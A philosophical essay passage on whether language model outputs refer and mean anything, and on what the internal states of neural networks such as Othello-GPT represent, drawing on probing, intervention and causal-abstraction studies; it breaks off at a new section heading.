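If a language model produces the sentence "Peano taught in Bologna", we would normally call this a mistake about Giuseppe Peano, the Italian mathematician, who taught in Turin. But if an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that spelled the same sentence, most philosophers would say that the trail was neither true nor false, because it didn't mean anything. A photocopy of an encyclopaedia that makes the same mistake, however, can be wrong about Peano even though the photocopier has no thoughts about him.

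The model's sentence doesn't need original content to refer. A sentence written by a person also has only derived content, as a map does. The model's words might derive their content from the people who wrote its training texts, or from something in the model itself. If they derive it only from their readers, they don't refer, just as the ant's trail doesn't.

Whether a model's words refer affects how we judge what it produces. Baggio and Murphy point out in *On the referential capacity of language models* that if "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to nobody, we can't say that some of the biography is true and some of it false. We could only assess what various readers made of it.

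### The octopus and the coconut

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they called the observable side of language, such as marks or bytes, its form, and took meaning to be a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. On this view, a system trained only on text has access to forms but not to the things outside language that they relate to.

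They illustrated this with an octopus that eavesdrops on two people and learns to use their words correctly. In Piantadosi and Hill's retelling (*Meaning without reference in large language models*, 2022), the octopus wouldn't know how to pick out a coconut if it suddenly had to. Knowing which words go with "coconut" wouldn't help, because the octopus has never encountered the things those words stand for either.

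This was a fair description of the language models of the time. It shows that the octopus can't recognise coconuts, but not that its word "coconut" fails to refer to them. Many people who couldn't pick out a zither can still refer to zithers, for example when they ask what one costs.

### Inheriting a name

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen developed this reply in 2024. In one of their examples, Luke reads an article that consists of one sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. Kurt Gödel proved this, so Luke's only belief about Peano is false. Yet Luke has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, because the name came to him through a chain of speakers and writers that leads back to Peano.

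Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person can refer to Peano with a name she got from a community that uses it for him, however little she knows about him.
2. A model gets the name "Peano" from texts in which people use it for him.
3. So if a model belongs to the community in the way that matters, its uses of "Peano" also refer to him.

Bender and Koller said that models receive only forms. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that these forms have a history of use, which connects them to things in the world even if the model has no other access to those things.

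Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history doesn't determine what it refers to. History can explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, the liquid on Putnam's Twin Earth, because only H₂O played a part in the history of our word. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because there was oxygen wherever there was H₂O. Saying that we defer to chemists doesn't help much either, because we would need to explain which of their uses we defer to. A chemist who wants a warm water bath, for example, will accept water that would be useless in an experiment sensitive to isotopes.

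This is the problem of the explorer and the tiger again, and it refutes the view that history alone fixes reference. However, it may not need to be solved anew for language models. If something about people made "water" refer to H₂O, later users of the word could inherit that reference without repeating whatever established it, just as Luke inherited the reference of "Peano".

We would still have to explain what makes the model's use of a name a continuation of ours. Kripke thought that a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she learned it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and decide to give it to your pet aardvark, you don't refer to the emperor when you call the aardvark. Ostertag concludes that a model's words could in principle refer if models could have such intentions, or if reference didn't require them, but he doubts that either is true.

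Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't describe it, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it. There is also reason to doubt that every link in the chain needs this intention. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, notes that Kripke added the requirement to deal with people who reuse a name for something new. The aardvark example shows that a new intention can break a chain, but not that a chain breaks whenever an intention is missing.

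### Baggio and Murphy's rejoinder

Baggio and Murphy accept a limited version of the argument but say it covers few words. "Peano" can be traced back to a man, but they think "democracy" leads back to concepts that organise what people know and do, rather than to any object or event. What words like "here", "now" and "us" refer to depends on who is speaking, when and where, and it isn't clear where a model is.

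They are right about "here", at least for a system that runs in several data centres at once. "Democracy" is a weaker example. If the word has a meaning for people, a model might inherit that meaning along with the word, regardless of how the word got it. The inheritance argument requires a causal chain between our use of a word and the model's, but not every chain has to end in an object.

Baggio and Murphy's more basic objection is that words never refer. People use words to refer to things, and they can do this because they have concepts and intentions. A text message from Luke and an ant's trail that looks just like it give a reader the same data. The difference, they say, is that we suspect Luke of meaning something. But how a thing came about can matter even when we can't see any difference, as with a forged banknote that looks exactly like a real one.

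Baggio and Murphy also suggest a compromise, in which a model can't refer to electrons but the text it generates can be about them, as it would be if a person had written it. This gives Mandelkern and Linzen much of what they wanted, because a text about electrons that describes them wrongly is inaccurate, and so has content.

### Whether literal meaning requires an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject even this much. They argue that words have literal meaning on a particular occasion only if someone produced them with the right kind of intention, and that language models have no such intentions.

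For the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a cricket bat, as everyone else can see, and they take her to be talking about that. Most of us would still say that her statement is false, because she meant the animal. Her intention seems to settle what her word meant, even though all her listeners understood it differently.

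Pronouns raise the same problem. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" has at least four readings, since either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them. A human writer's intention would determine which reading is correct, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that nothing would determine this if a model produced the sentences without such an intention.

These examples show that some outputs might be indeterminate, but not that all of them are meaningless. To reach that conclusion, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every expression is ambiguous in a sense. The same marks could belong to any number of possible languages, and even within English a "boot" is footwear in Toronto but may be part of a car in London. Something has to connect the speaker to one set of conventions, and they think her intention can do this without her considering the matter.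 The intention can be implicit, which means roughly that her thought about the animal, rather than one about sports equipment, explains why she said "bat".

They offer several reasons for thinking that models lack even implicit intentions. A model first breaks text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. They say that "bat" receives the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can also learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors records which kind of data they came from. Finally, its training rewards it only for predicting tokens.

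The claim about the vector for "bat" is true only of the first step. As Grindrod explains, a transformer then repeatedly adjusts each word's vector based on the words around it, so "bat" near "cave" ends up with a different vector from "bat" near "wicket". The point about proteins isn't decisive either. Nerve impulses from the eye and the ear are much alike, but this doesn't prevent us from seeing and hearing. The point about training is the strongest of the three, but a system may learn much more than which tokens follow which in order to predict text. Whether its internal states have content of their own is a further question.

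If models do lack such intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to explain why the models' outputs seem meaningful. They say we pretend that a competent speaker produced them. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that a bat can, you naturally take "bat" to mean the animal, and you may learn something. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no fact about what the word meant, and they call the meaning you gave it "ersatz".

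The chatbot produced "bat" because your question was about mammals, and it would probably have produced something quite different if you had asked about cricket. If an ant's trail had happened to spell the same word, it would have done so whatever you had asked. The chatbot's output is therefore connected to one of the word's meanings in a way that doesn't depend on how you read it. Whether that connection is enough for literal meaning is open to dispute, but it is more than a pretence of meaning.

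### A name that mostly belongs to someone else

Some philosophers think reference doesn't require intentions. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that we should remove the specifically human features from our theories of reference before applying them to AI. Hattiangadi and Schoubye quote Cappelen and Dever's proposed principle, which is roughly that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. If most of what a model learned in connection with the name "Peano" came from Peano, then it denotes him, even if much of that information is false.

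Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models have no way of storing information about people, for the reasons they gave earlier. They add that causes have many effects, few of which represent anything. Their most useful objection concerns shared names, such as Muhammad, which millions of men have. There may be no one man who is the dominant source of what a model learned with that name, or the dominant source may be a famous boxer. If it is the boxer, a model that told another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer.

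A full name makes the problem clearer. Suppose a dentist in Leeds is called Michael Jordan, and his practice uses a chatbot to arrange appointments. A patient asks when Michael Jordan is free, and the chatbot checks the diary and answers, "Michael Jordan can see you on Tuesday." Almost every training text that contained the name was about the basketball player. If the dominant source in training fixed the reference, the name in the chatbot's answer would refer to the basketball player instead of the dentist.

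Cappelen and Dever say only that a system *can* denote its dominant source, so they could allow it to denote something else on this occasion. They would then have to explain what determines which it denotes. One natural repair is to appeal to the source of the information behind this particular answer, which was the diary, and so the dentist.

But suppose the chatbot adds, "He has won six championships." This information came from texts about the player and is true of him, so the repaired principle implies that the chatbot has said something true about him. But surely it has said something false about the dentist. The simplest causal account failed in the same way in the case of Joan and the cow.

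The inheritance argument handles this case better. The patient used the name for her dentist, and the chatbot took it from her question, so "he" in its reply refers to the dentist even if the information came from the sports pages. A model can get a name from a conversation as well as from training, and when the two conflict, the conversation usually seems to matter more to what the name refers to. We judge people in the same way, since if the receptionist had confused the two men, we would say she was wrong about the dentist.

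### Libraries and photocopiers

If models inherit the meanings of their words, they might be more like an elaborate printing press than like speakers. The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared them to libraries, which are also cultural technologies that pass on what people know. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism and ask whether it can explain how a model's text has meaning.

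When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word has what is called basic meaning. The same word in the thousandth printed copy, or even in an accidental photocopy, has derivative meaning, because a causal chain connects it to what she wrote. Language models, however, often produce sentences that no one has written before, so these sentences can't be copies.

Lederman and Mahowald begin with a program much simpler than a language model, which picks single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word it prints is a copy and keeps its meaning. But if five of them happened to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they would not make a meaningful sentence, because they would be in that order only by chance. A second program takes a real sentence about Shakespeare and replaces his name with another from its texts, so that it prints "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false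 but meaningful, although nobody wrote it, because the program preserves the structure of the original.

A sentence can be grammatical but meaningless, like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald propose that a new sentence inherits meaning if the system that produced it is sensitive to whether its source texts are intelligible. Modern models seem to meet this condition, since they nearly always produce intelligible text and would presumably produce gibberish if they had been trained on gibberish.

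Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. They imagine a community whose sentences look exactly like English and occur in the same patterns, but mean very different things. A model trained on that community's texts would produce the same outputs as one trained on ours, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that meaning makes no difference to the model.

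A photocopier would also make the same marks on the page whatever the words meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful. A copy made in the imaginary community would mean what its original meant there. So a process can pass on meaning without responding to it. The better question is whether a model preserves enough of how people combine words for its new sentences to mean what they would mean if a person said them. Models seem to do this for ordinary sentences about Shakespeare.

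### Whose intention fixes a new name?

Inheritance can't explain what a name refers to if nobody has used it before. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. They think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. It is very unlikely that any training text used the name for him.

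They describe a harder task, which they didn't test systematically. A model draws a new picture with typed characters, names its parts and then describes it. Nobody could have named those parts earlier, because the picture didn't exist until the model drew it.

If the model has no intentions, someone else's intentions might determine what these new names refer to. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people and find a problem with each.

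| Whose intentions | Why they might help | Lederman and Mahowald's difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers in training | They steer it towards human goals | Models without such training probably coin names too |
| The model's makers | They may intend its words to have their usual meanings, as a thermometer's maker intends any reading to stand for a temperature | Another team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
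| The person who wrote the prompt | She may intend the name to stand for whoever the text describes | The same prompt could arise by chance |
| The reader | She understands the name in a certain way | She could understand marks made by the wind in the same way |

They consider the reader the most promising of the four. But the objection to choosing the prompt's author is weaker than it looks. If a random process had typed the prompt, "Marion Starlight" might not refer to anyone, and the case is so strange that our judgements about it may be unreliable. In the actual case, people asked for a name that would stand for a historical figure.

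"Marion Starlight" might instead get its reference from the description that comes with it, whose words the model inherited, like "Jack the Ripper" in Lewis's example. But the description may not pick out one person. Saint-Just and Couthon also served on the Committee of Public Safety and died with Robespierre, and the line about the pamphlet might make a reader think of someone else. If the name refers to Robespierre and not to whoever best fits the description, something besides the description must determine its reference.

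We could look for signs of such a choice by returning to the same point in the conversation many times and asking who Marion Starlight was. If the model answered "Robespierre" every time, that would be some evidence that the answer was already settled. If it sometimes answered "Saint-Just", perhaps nothing had settled it, and the model made the choice only when it first answered. A person playing the game would normally have someone in mind from the start.

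Lederman and Mahowald go further, arguing that the simplest explanation of the model's behaviour is that it intends the name to stand for Robespierre. This explanation would also predict its answers to further questions. On the kind of interpretationism they discuss, an intention that explains behaviour this well is real, so anyone who thinks this view might be true should become somewhat more confident that models have intentions. That follows, but the increase may be small. Lewis and Williams also care about a system's inner workings, so they would want to know what in the model corresponded to the intention.

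### Linguistic meaning without a speaker's thoughts

Grindrod thinks philosophers have been applying the wrong theories to language models. They have asked whether models meet the conditions set by theories of mental content, such as teleosemantics, and he agrees that a model trained only to predict the next word probably doesn't. Its task concerns relations between words, and it could learn the task just as well from an artificial language in which no word stood for anything. But models produce language, so he proposes using theories of what words mean instead.

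The philosopher Gareth Evans said that behind each name is a practice in which a community shares information about the thing named. Producers deal with the thing directly and add to the information, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we can still use it to talk about him. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers too, since they can state and rephrase a great deal of what people associate with a name. Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in the practice, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

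Millikan's theory of language requires even less of the speaker. Words survive because both speakers and hearers benefit from their use, just as beavers' splashes survive because they get other beavers out of danger. A particular use of a word gets its meaning from this history, not from what is in the user's mind. The ant's marks aren't part of the history, because the usefulness of the words played no role in producing them. That usefulness does help explain a language model's output, because the model has learned from countless cases in which people found the words useful.

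This is a good answer to the claim that literal meaning always requires an intention. Intentions may have been needed to set up the conventions of English without being needed every time someone, or something, follows them. It is less helpful with the two Michael Jordans, since the name has a history with both. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's suggestion that later events can help settle what a word referred to. The patient's arrival at the surgery on Tuesday might then count in favour of the dentist. But it seems odd to say that nobody could have known whom the chatbot meant until she arrived, and her question already settles the matter.

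### Meaning from a word's role

Piantadosi and Hill question whether a word needs a referent to mean something. We understand "perpetual motion machine", though there can't be one. We also know what postage stamps are, but stamps could be made of glass, or exist only online, or be scents that intelligent ants left on their letters. These would all have the same role, which is that you pay for them and they get your letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning comes mainly from its connections with other words and ideas, and reference is one optional part of it.

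Models capture many of these connections between concepts. Piantadosi and Hill argue that this isn't surprising, because people's concepts shaped the texts from which models learn. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that describing models as "stochastic parrots", which repeat words without understanding them, depends on a theory that meaning requires reference and intentions. Someone who explains meaning by conceptual roles needn't accept that theory.

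Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a pattern of connections has too many interpretations. A model may use "and" exactly as the rules of logic require, but an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern without expressing conjunction. They say the pattern expresses conjunction only if the things it connects already express something true or false.

The reply is stronger for "Peano" or "water" than for "and". Putnam's permutations would change what "Peano" refers to without changing its role. If one model were trained on texts from Earth in 1750 and another on texts from Twin Earth in the same year, "water" would have the same role in both, although on Twin Earth the word referred to XYZ. Inheritance can explain this difference in reference, but conceptual role can't. However, inheritance does little to explain why a model's use of a word counts as a use of that word at all, and a suitable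 role is plausibly required for that. For example, a program that printed "Peano" after every comma would have got the name from us, but it would hardly be referring to Peano.

### Models that see and act

Bender and Koller's octopus had only words. Many current models also take in photographs and can often pick out the coconut in them, so the argument from text-only training doesn't apply to these models as it stands. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they still don't have direct access to the world, because they receive a representation shaped by a particular task. But Joan sees horses only through her retina, so if indirect access ruled out reference, it would rule it out for us too.

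Images help little with a name like "Peano", whose reference a model still has to inherit from earlier uses. They matter most for things that nobody has written about. Suppose a model manages a greenhouse through a camera and reports that the pot on the left is cracked. No chain of earlier uses leads to this pot, so if the report refers to it, that is because the pot affected the camera. The problem of distance then returns, because the pot affects the model only through a pattern in an image file.

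In Evans's terms, the model would now be a producer, because it adds information about the pot that people can use. It would also be easier to say what "here" meant in its reports.

When a language model acts through tools, its commands have effects that don't depend on how anyone interprets them. If it sends a command to water bed four and opens the valve for bed five, the wrong plants get wet. If it was rewarded in training for watering the right beds, its commands may also have acquired a function that concerns beds and not only words, which Grindrod found missing in next-word prediction. He doubts that a relatively minor stage of training could determine whether a model's words have meaning. This doubt has less force if training on such tasks accounts for much of what a system can do.

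Now suppose the model labels three seedlings A, B and C in its own notes and uses the labels each day to decide how much water each one gets. No person chose the labels or reads the notes. Yet "B" is connected to a particular seedling through both the camera and the valve, so it is a better candidate than "Marion Starlight" for a new name that doesn't depend on anybody's intentions towards it. It is less clear what "B" names. If someone swapped two of the seedlings overnight, the model might give the water meant for B to the seedling now in B's place. This would be a mistake if "B" named the plant, but not if it named the place on the bench. Before the swap, the notes and the valves would have worked the same way on either reading.

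## What the internal states of neural networks represent

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to sort photographs of moles. The developers have labelled one of the network's two outputs "melanoma" and the other "harmless". If they swapped the labels, the same activity would stand for the opposite diagnosis, although nothing in the network would have changed. People also chose what the inputs stand for, by deciding which numbers would represent the colour of each pixel in the photograph.

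Nobody stipulates what the activations in a network's hidden layers represent, but they could still get content in two ways. Scientists might give them content by using the network as a model of something, such as skin disease. Or the activations might represent something because of what they do inside the network, whether or not anyone studies it. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, distinguishes these two ideas, which researchers often conflate because they call both "representation".

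The word "feature" causes similar trouble. According to *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post on research into how neural networks work, the same papers use "feature" for both a state inside a network and the thing in the world that the state responds to, such as a dog's floppy ear. The state is a vehicle and the ear is its supposed content. A researcher can find the vehicle without having shown what its content is.

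### Networks as scientific models

Duede argues that a trained network represents its target, because scientists take its inputs and outputs to stand for things like a person's height or weight. But it doesn't follow that each part of the network stands for part of the target. In a simple formula that predicts weight from height, one number gives the extra kilograms for each extra centimetre. We usually have no such interpretation for a number in the middle of a large network. Duede therefore compares these networks to highly idealised models, which leave out or distort most of what they model.

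In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan makes a similar comparison. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled segregation with pieces on a board that moved whenever too few of their neighbours were like them. No city works this way, but the board can still support the conclusion that weak preferences make a city susceptible to segregation, provided we have a rule for turning facts about the board into claims about cities. Sullivan thinks we can do the same with a network that classifies moles. Researchers first work out which features of a picture affected the network's answer, then use a rule to turn this into a claim about moles, for example that a certain pattern of pigment may indicate melanoma.

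Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, objects that scientists rarely take a network's parts to stand for anything. They run the network and use its prediction. Kieval thinks methods for looking inside a network don't help, because they explain how the network reaches its answers, not how the phenomenon being studied works. Kieval allows an exception for networks whose design reflects knowledge of the subject. The designers of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, made its estimated distances conform to the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. Kieval calls this "indirect characterization" of the phenomenon.

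Such a design gives scientists a reason to trust the network but, as Kieval acknowledges, it doesn't show which internal state stands for which distance. If scientists settled this by adopting a rule of interpretation, the states would have derived content. To find out whether the states represent anything for the network itself, we have to look at how they vary and what they do.

### Reading a board from activations

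The best-known experiments of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million Othello games, which a program had generated by making random legal moves. Each move was a symbol for one of the 60 squares that are empty at the start, and the network received neither the rules nor any information about a board. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games can't explain this, because when Li and colleagues removed all the games that began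 with one of the four possible opening moves, a network trained on the rest still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

The researchers used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board. A probe is a separate program that learns to predict some property from a network's activations. Here it received the 512 numbers that made up the network's state at one layer and predicted whether a given square was black, white or empty. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. It then picks the answer with the highest score. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

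The linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27% for linear probes on a network with random weights. The best nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time on the trained network, but about 25% of the time on the random one. Training had evidently made the board position much easier to recover.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) connects probing with informational theories of content. If a probe can identify a square as black from the activations alone, the activations carry information about that square. This is correct, but carrying information is a weak condition. The list of moves determines the whole position, so any state from which we could recover the moves carries complete information about the board. It also carries information about the number of moves and whether the third one was in a corner. An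 informational theory needs a way to choose among these contents, and a successful probe doesn't provide one.

Another risk is that the probe itself works out the board position. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a network that stores only the list of moves, and a probe that learned the rules of Othello during its own training. This probe could reconstruct the board even though nothing in the network represented it. The poor results with random weights make this less likely, but they don't show that Othello-GPT uses the information the probe finds.

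### Changing the board inside the network

Researchers test whether a network uses a state by changing the activations and observing what the network does next. Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's activations until the probe's output for one disc switched colour, and then let the network finish its calculation. They compared the legal moves on the altered board with an equal number of the network's most likely moves, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed.

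They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a real game and 1,000 that can't. The network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors for the first group and 0.06 for the second. Without the intervention, they would have averaged about 2.7 and 2.6 errors by the same standard.

No legal series of moves leads to the impossible positions, yet the network predicted the moves that would be legal on such a board. Its states therefore seem to work as a record of individual squares, which it can combine in new ways. This is evidence against the suggestion that the activations only summarise the moves so far, and that the board is the researchers' way of describing this summary.

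Goldstein and Levinstein connect interventions with Fodor's requirement that representations have causal powers. The experiments don't test Fodor's separate theory of asymmetric dependence, but they support a theory like Shea's, on which a state represents something partly because its relation to that thing explains how the system succeeds. Othello-GPT finds legal moves because its states correspond to the squares, and it makes predictable errors when researchers break the correspondence.

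### Whether "mine" was discovered or chosen

Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the position in a nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) examined the same network, but asked whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was rather than what colour it was. They called the two possibilities "mine" and "yours".

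| Type of probe | What it had to predict for each square | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

These figures come from Nanda and colleagues' paper. Li and colleagues' own linear probes had been slightly more accurate on black and white, at almost 80%.

A little algebra shows how a linear probe could fail on colour while succeeding on ownership. Suppose the activations contain two separate numbers. The first, m, is 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. The second, t, is 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. A linear probe for colour computes am + bt + k, where a, b and k are numbers that it learns, and answers "black" if the total is above zero. A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's turn, so the probe needs

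a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0.

Adding these gives 2k > 0. A disc is white if it is mine on White's turn or yours on Black's turn, so the probe also needs

a − b + k < 0 and −a + b + k < 0.

Adding these gives 2k < 0, so no choice of numbers will work. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour, because the colour is m × t.

Nanda and colleagues also intervened by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations to make a disc "mine" or "yours". This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. Making a disc disappear left 0.02 errors. Some parts of the network drew information only from every second move, as we would expect if the network sorted moves by player.

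They took the episode as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white had seemed the obvious way to describe the discs. They also suggested that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. In their example, a network that calculates gravity contains a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared.

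The two cases differ, however. If you know the distance, you know its square, and vice versa, so the two descriptions of the neuron are equivalent. Whether a disc is "mine" depends on whose turn it is as well as its color, so a black disc that is mine on one turn is yours on the next. Nanda and colleagues found that the same direction in the network's activations goes with black discs on Black's turns and white discs on White's, and they could have found otherwise.

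Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both sides and plays for neither, but the researchers' label "mine" suggests that it is one of the players. A more neutral label would be "same colour as the player to move", which also describes the information the task requires. The rules treat the two colours alike, so if every disc changed colour and the other player moved next, the same moves would be legal.

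People also decided which symbol would stand for which corner of a real board. The states inside the network determine how the squares relate to one another, but not which corner is which. The starting position looks the same if we turn the board through 180 degrees or flip it across either diagonal. If we relabelled every square accordingly, the games would still follow the rules, and the random games would be just as likely as before. So nothing in the pattern of these games distinguishes square A1 from square H8, in the opposite corner.

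Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They found that the models learned very similar features of the board, which could be matched to the board with up to 99% accuracy without supervision. This makes it unlikely that the features are a quirk of one network. It doesn't settle what the states are about, since similar networks trained on the same games could share an unexpected content as easily as an expected one. *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a 2026 conference paper, also argues that similarity between models isn't enough to establish that AI models are converging on similar internal states because reality has a single underlying structure.

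### Mapping any network to any algorithm

Researchers often want to know which steps a network goes through, as well as what information it contains. They propose a simple algorithm, match its steps to parts of the network, and test the match with interventions. If changing a part of the network always has the effect that changing the corresponding step would have, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

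*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how little this can mean. One of its tasks uses sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the network should complete with "Juana". The paper tests a simple algorithm with one internal two-valued variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then picks the other name.

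To look for the switch, the experimenters run the network on two sentences for which the switch should have different settings. They translate the activations into a new set of numbers, copy some of these from one run to the other, and translate the result back into activations. The intervention succeeds if the network's answer then changes as the algorithm's would. The translation is called an alignment map, and a learning procedure finds the map that makes the most interventions succeed.

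Sutter and colleagues applied this method to language models with between 31 million and 410 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. With nonlinear maps, they matched the algorithm perfectly to models whose parameters were still random and which couldn't do the task at all. The two smallest models never learned the task, even after full training. Nonlinear maps still matched them to the algorithm, but less accurately than when their parameters were random. Linear maps gave more believable results. In the largest model, they came close to a perfect match only once the model had learned the task.

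Sutter and colleagues also prove that, if any map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs it, under these conditions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
3. Every possible output can be produced by some activations at each layer.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
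5. The network gives the right answers.

The result depends mostly on the second condition, that no two inputs produce the same activations. When this holds, the activations at any layer contain a complete record of the input. A sufficiently complicated map can compute from this record what the algorithm would do, and then produce activations that make the network give that answer. The map has then carried out the algorithm, and the network has only supplied the input and output the result. Newman's objection to structure and Putnam's claim about rocks relied on the same freedom to choose a mapping, but here the mapping also holds under interventions.

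The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that it would work for new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme case of overfitting. Their experiments are more worrying in this respect, because they tested the learned maps on examples they hadn't used for training.

The results weaken any argument that infers what a state represents directly from a successful intervention on it. They weaken the case that Othello-GPT represents the board much less. Nanda and colleagues used linear probes and intervened by adding one list of numbers, and it is hard to see how such simple operations could have done the network's work of playing Othello.

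### Many explanations of one small network

Even simple mappings can leave a choice between interpretations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it exhaustively.

First they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that do the whole task when everything else is removed. They found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 altogether. Next they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where interventions matched them. Both algorithms fitted, with a combined total of 159 perfect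 matches.

Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. The median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, but none of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Some of this is not disagreement about content. If a building has two staircases, either one can be removed and people can still reach the roof, but nobody has to decide which staircase is the real one. Similarly, the 85 circuits may show only that the network has redundant parts.

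Rival interpretations of a single neuron are a more serious problem. Like Shagrir's gate with three voltage levels, a neuron may compute AND or OR depending on whether we count its middle level of activity as 0 or 1. To choose, we should look at how later neurons respond to that activity. If they respond the same way to the middle and high levels, OR is the better description. If they respond differently to all three levels, we shouldn't describe the neuron as either gate.

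It is also unusually easy to find many interpretations of a network that computes XOR, because there are only four combinations of inputs. Most of the rival descriptions might conflict on a richer set of cases. Méloux and colleagues admit that their results may not carry over to large models, but they reasonably ask anyone who thinks they don't to show why the problem would disappear. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

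### Which mappings should count

One proposal is to allow only linear maps. The reason is that each layer of a network begins by multiplying its inputs by weights and adding them up, so it can easily pick out whatever is linearly encoded. A linear map is therefore a rough guide to what the rest of the network can use. However, Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks also encode some things nonlinearly. The Othello case shows another limitation, because researchers who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network did not represent the board.

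We could instead allow more complicated maps but penalise them for their complexity. Researchers have tried this with probes, for example by comparing a probe's accuracy with its ability to memorise arbitrary answers, or by measuring how long a description of the probe and its errors must be. Sutter and colleagues say that nobody has found a principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy. We should also trust a map more if it works on new kinds of input than if it works only on examples like those it learned from.

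Méloux and colleagues consider choosing the explanation with the fewest parts, but doubt that having one extra neuron is reason enough to reject a completely different account. In their experiments, this criterion still left more than one explanation. They prefer to require that an explanation account for all of the network's states, or at least justify leaving some out. They also suggest that we could stop looking for a single explanation if several let us predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but if two useful explanations assign different contents to a state, we can't tell from their usefulness which content it has.

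An intervention can also create the effect it seems to reveal. Méloux and colleagues describe a debate about whether some interventions activate "dormant pathways", connections that play no part in the network's normal operation. If they do, the altered state would control the output even though the original state did not.

A theory of content based on use suggests a better test than simplicity alone. A mapping should count only if, in normal operation, the rest of the network responds to the distinctions the mapping draws, and if the mapping's success doesn't depend on calculations within the mapping itself. This test excludes the mappings from random networks to algorithms. It can still leave several candidates for a state's content, because a state can correlate with several things that lead to the same response. To choose between them, a defender of teleosemantics would ask why the network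 has the state.

### Functions from training

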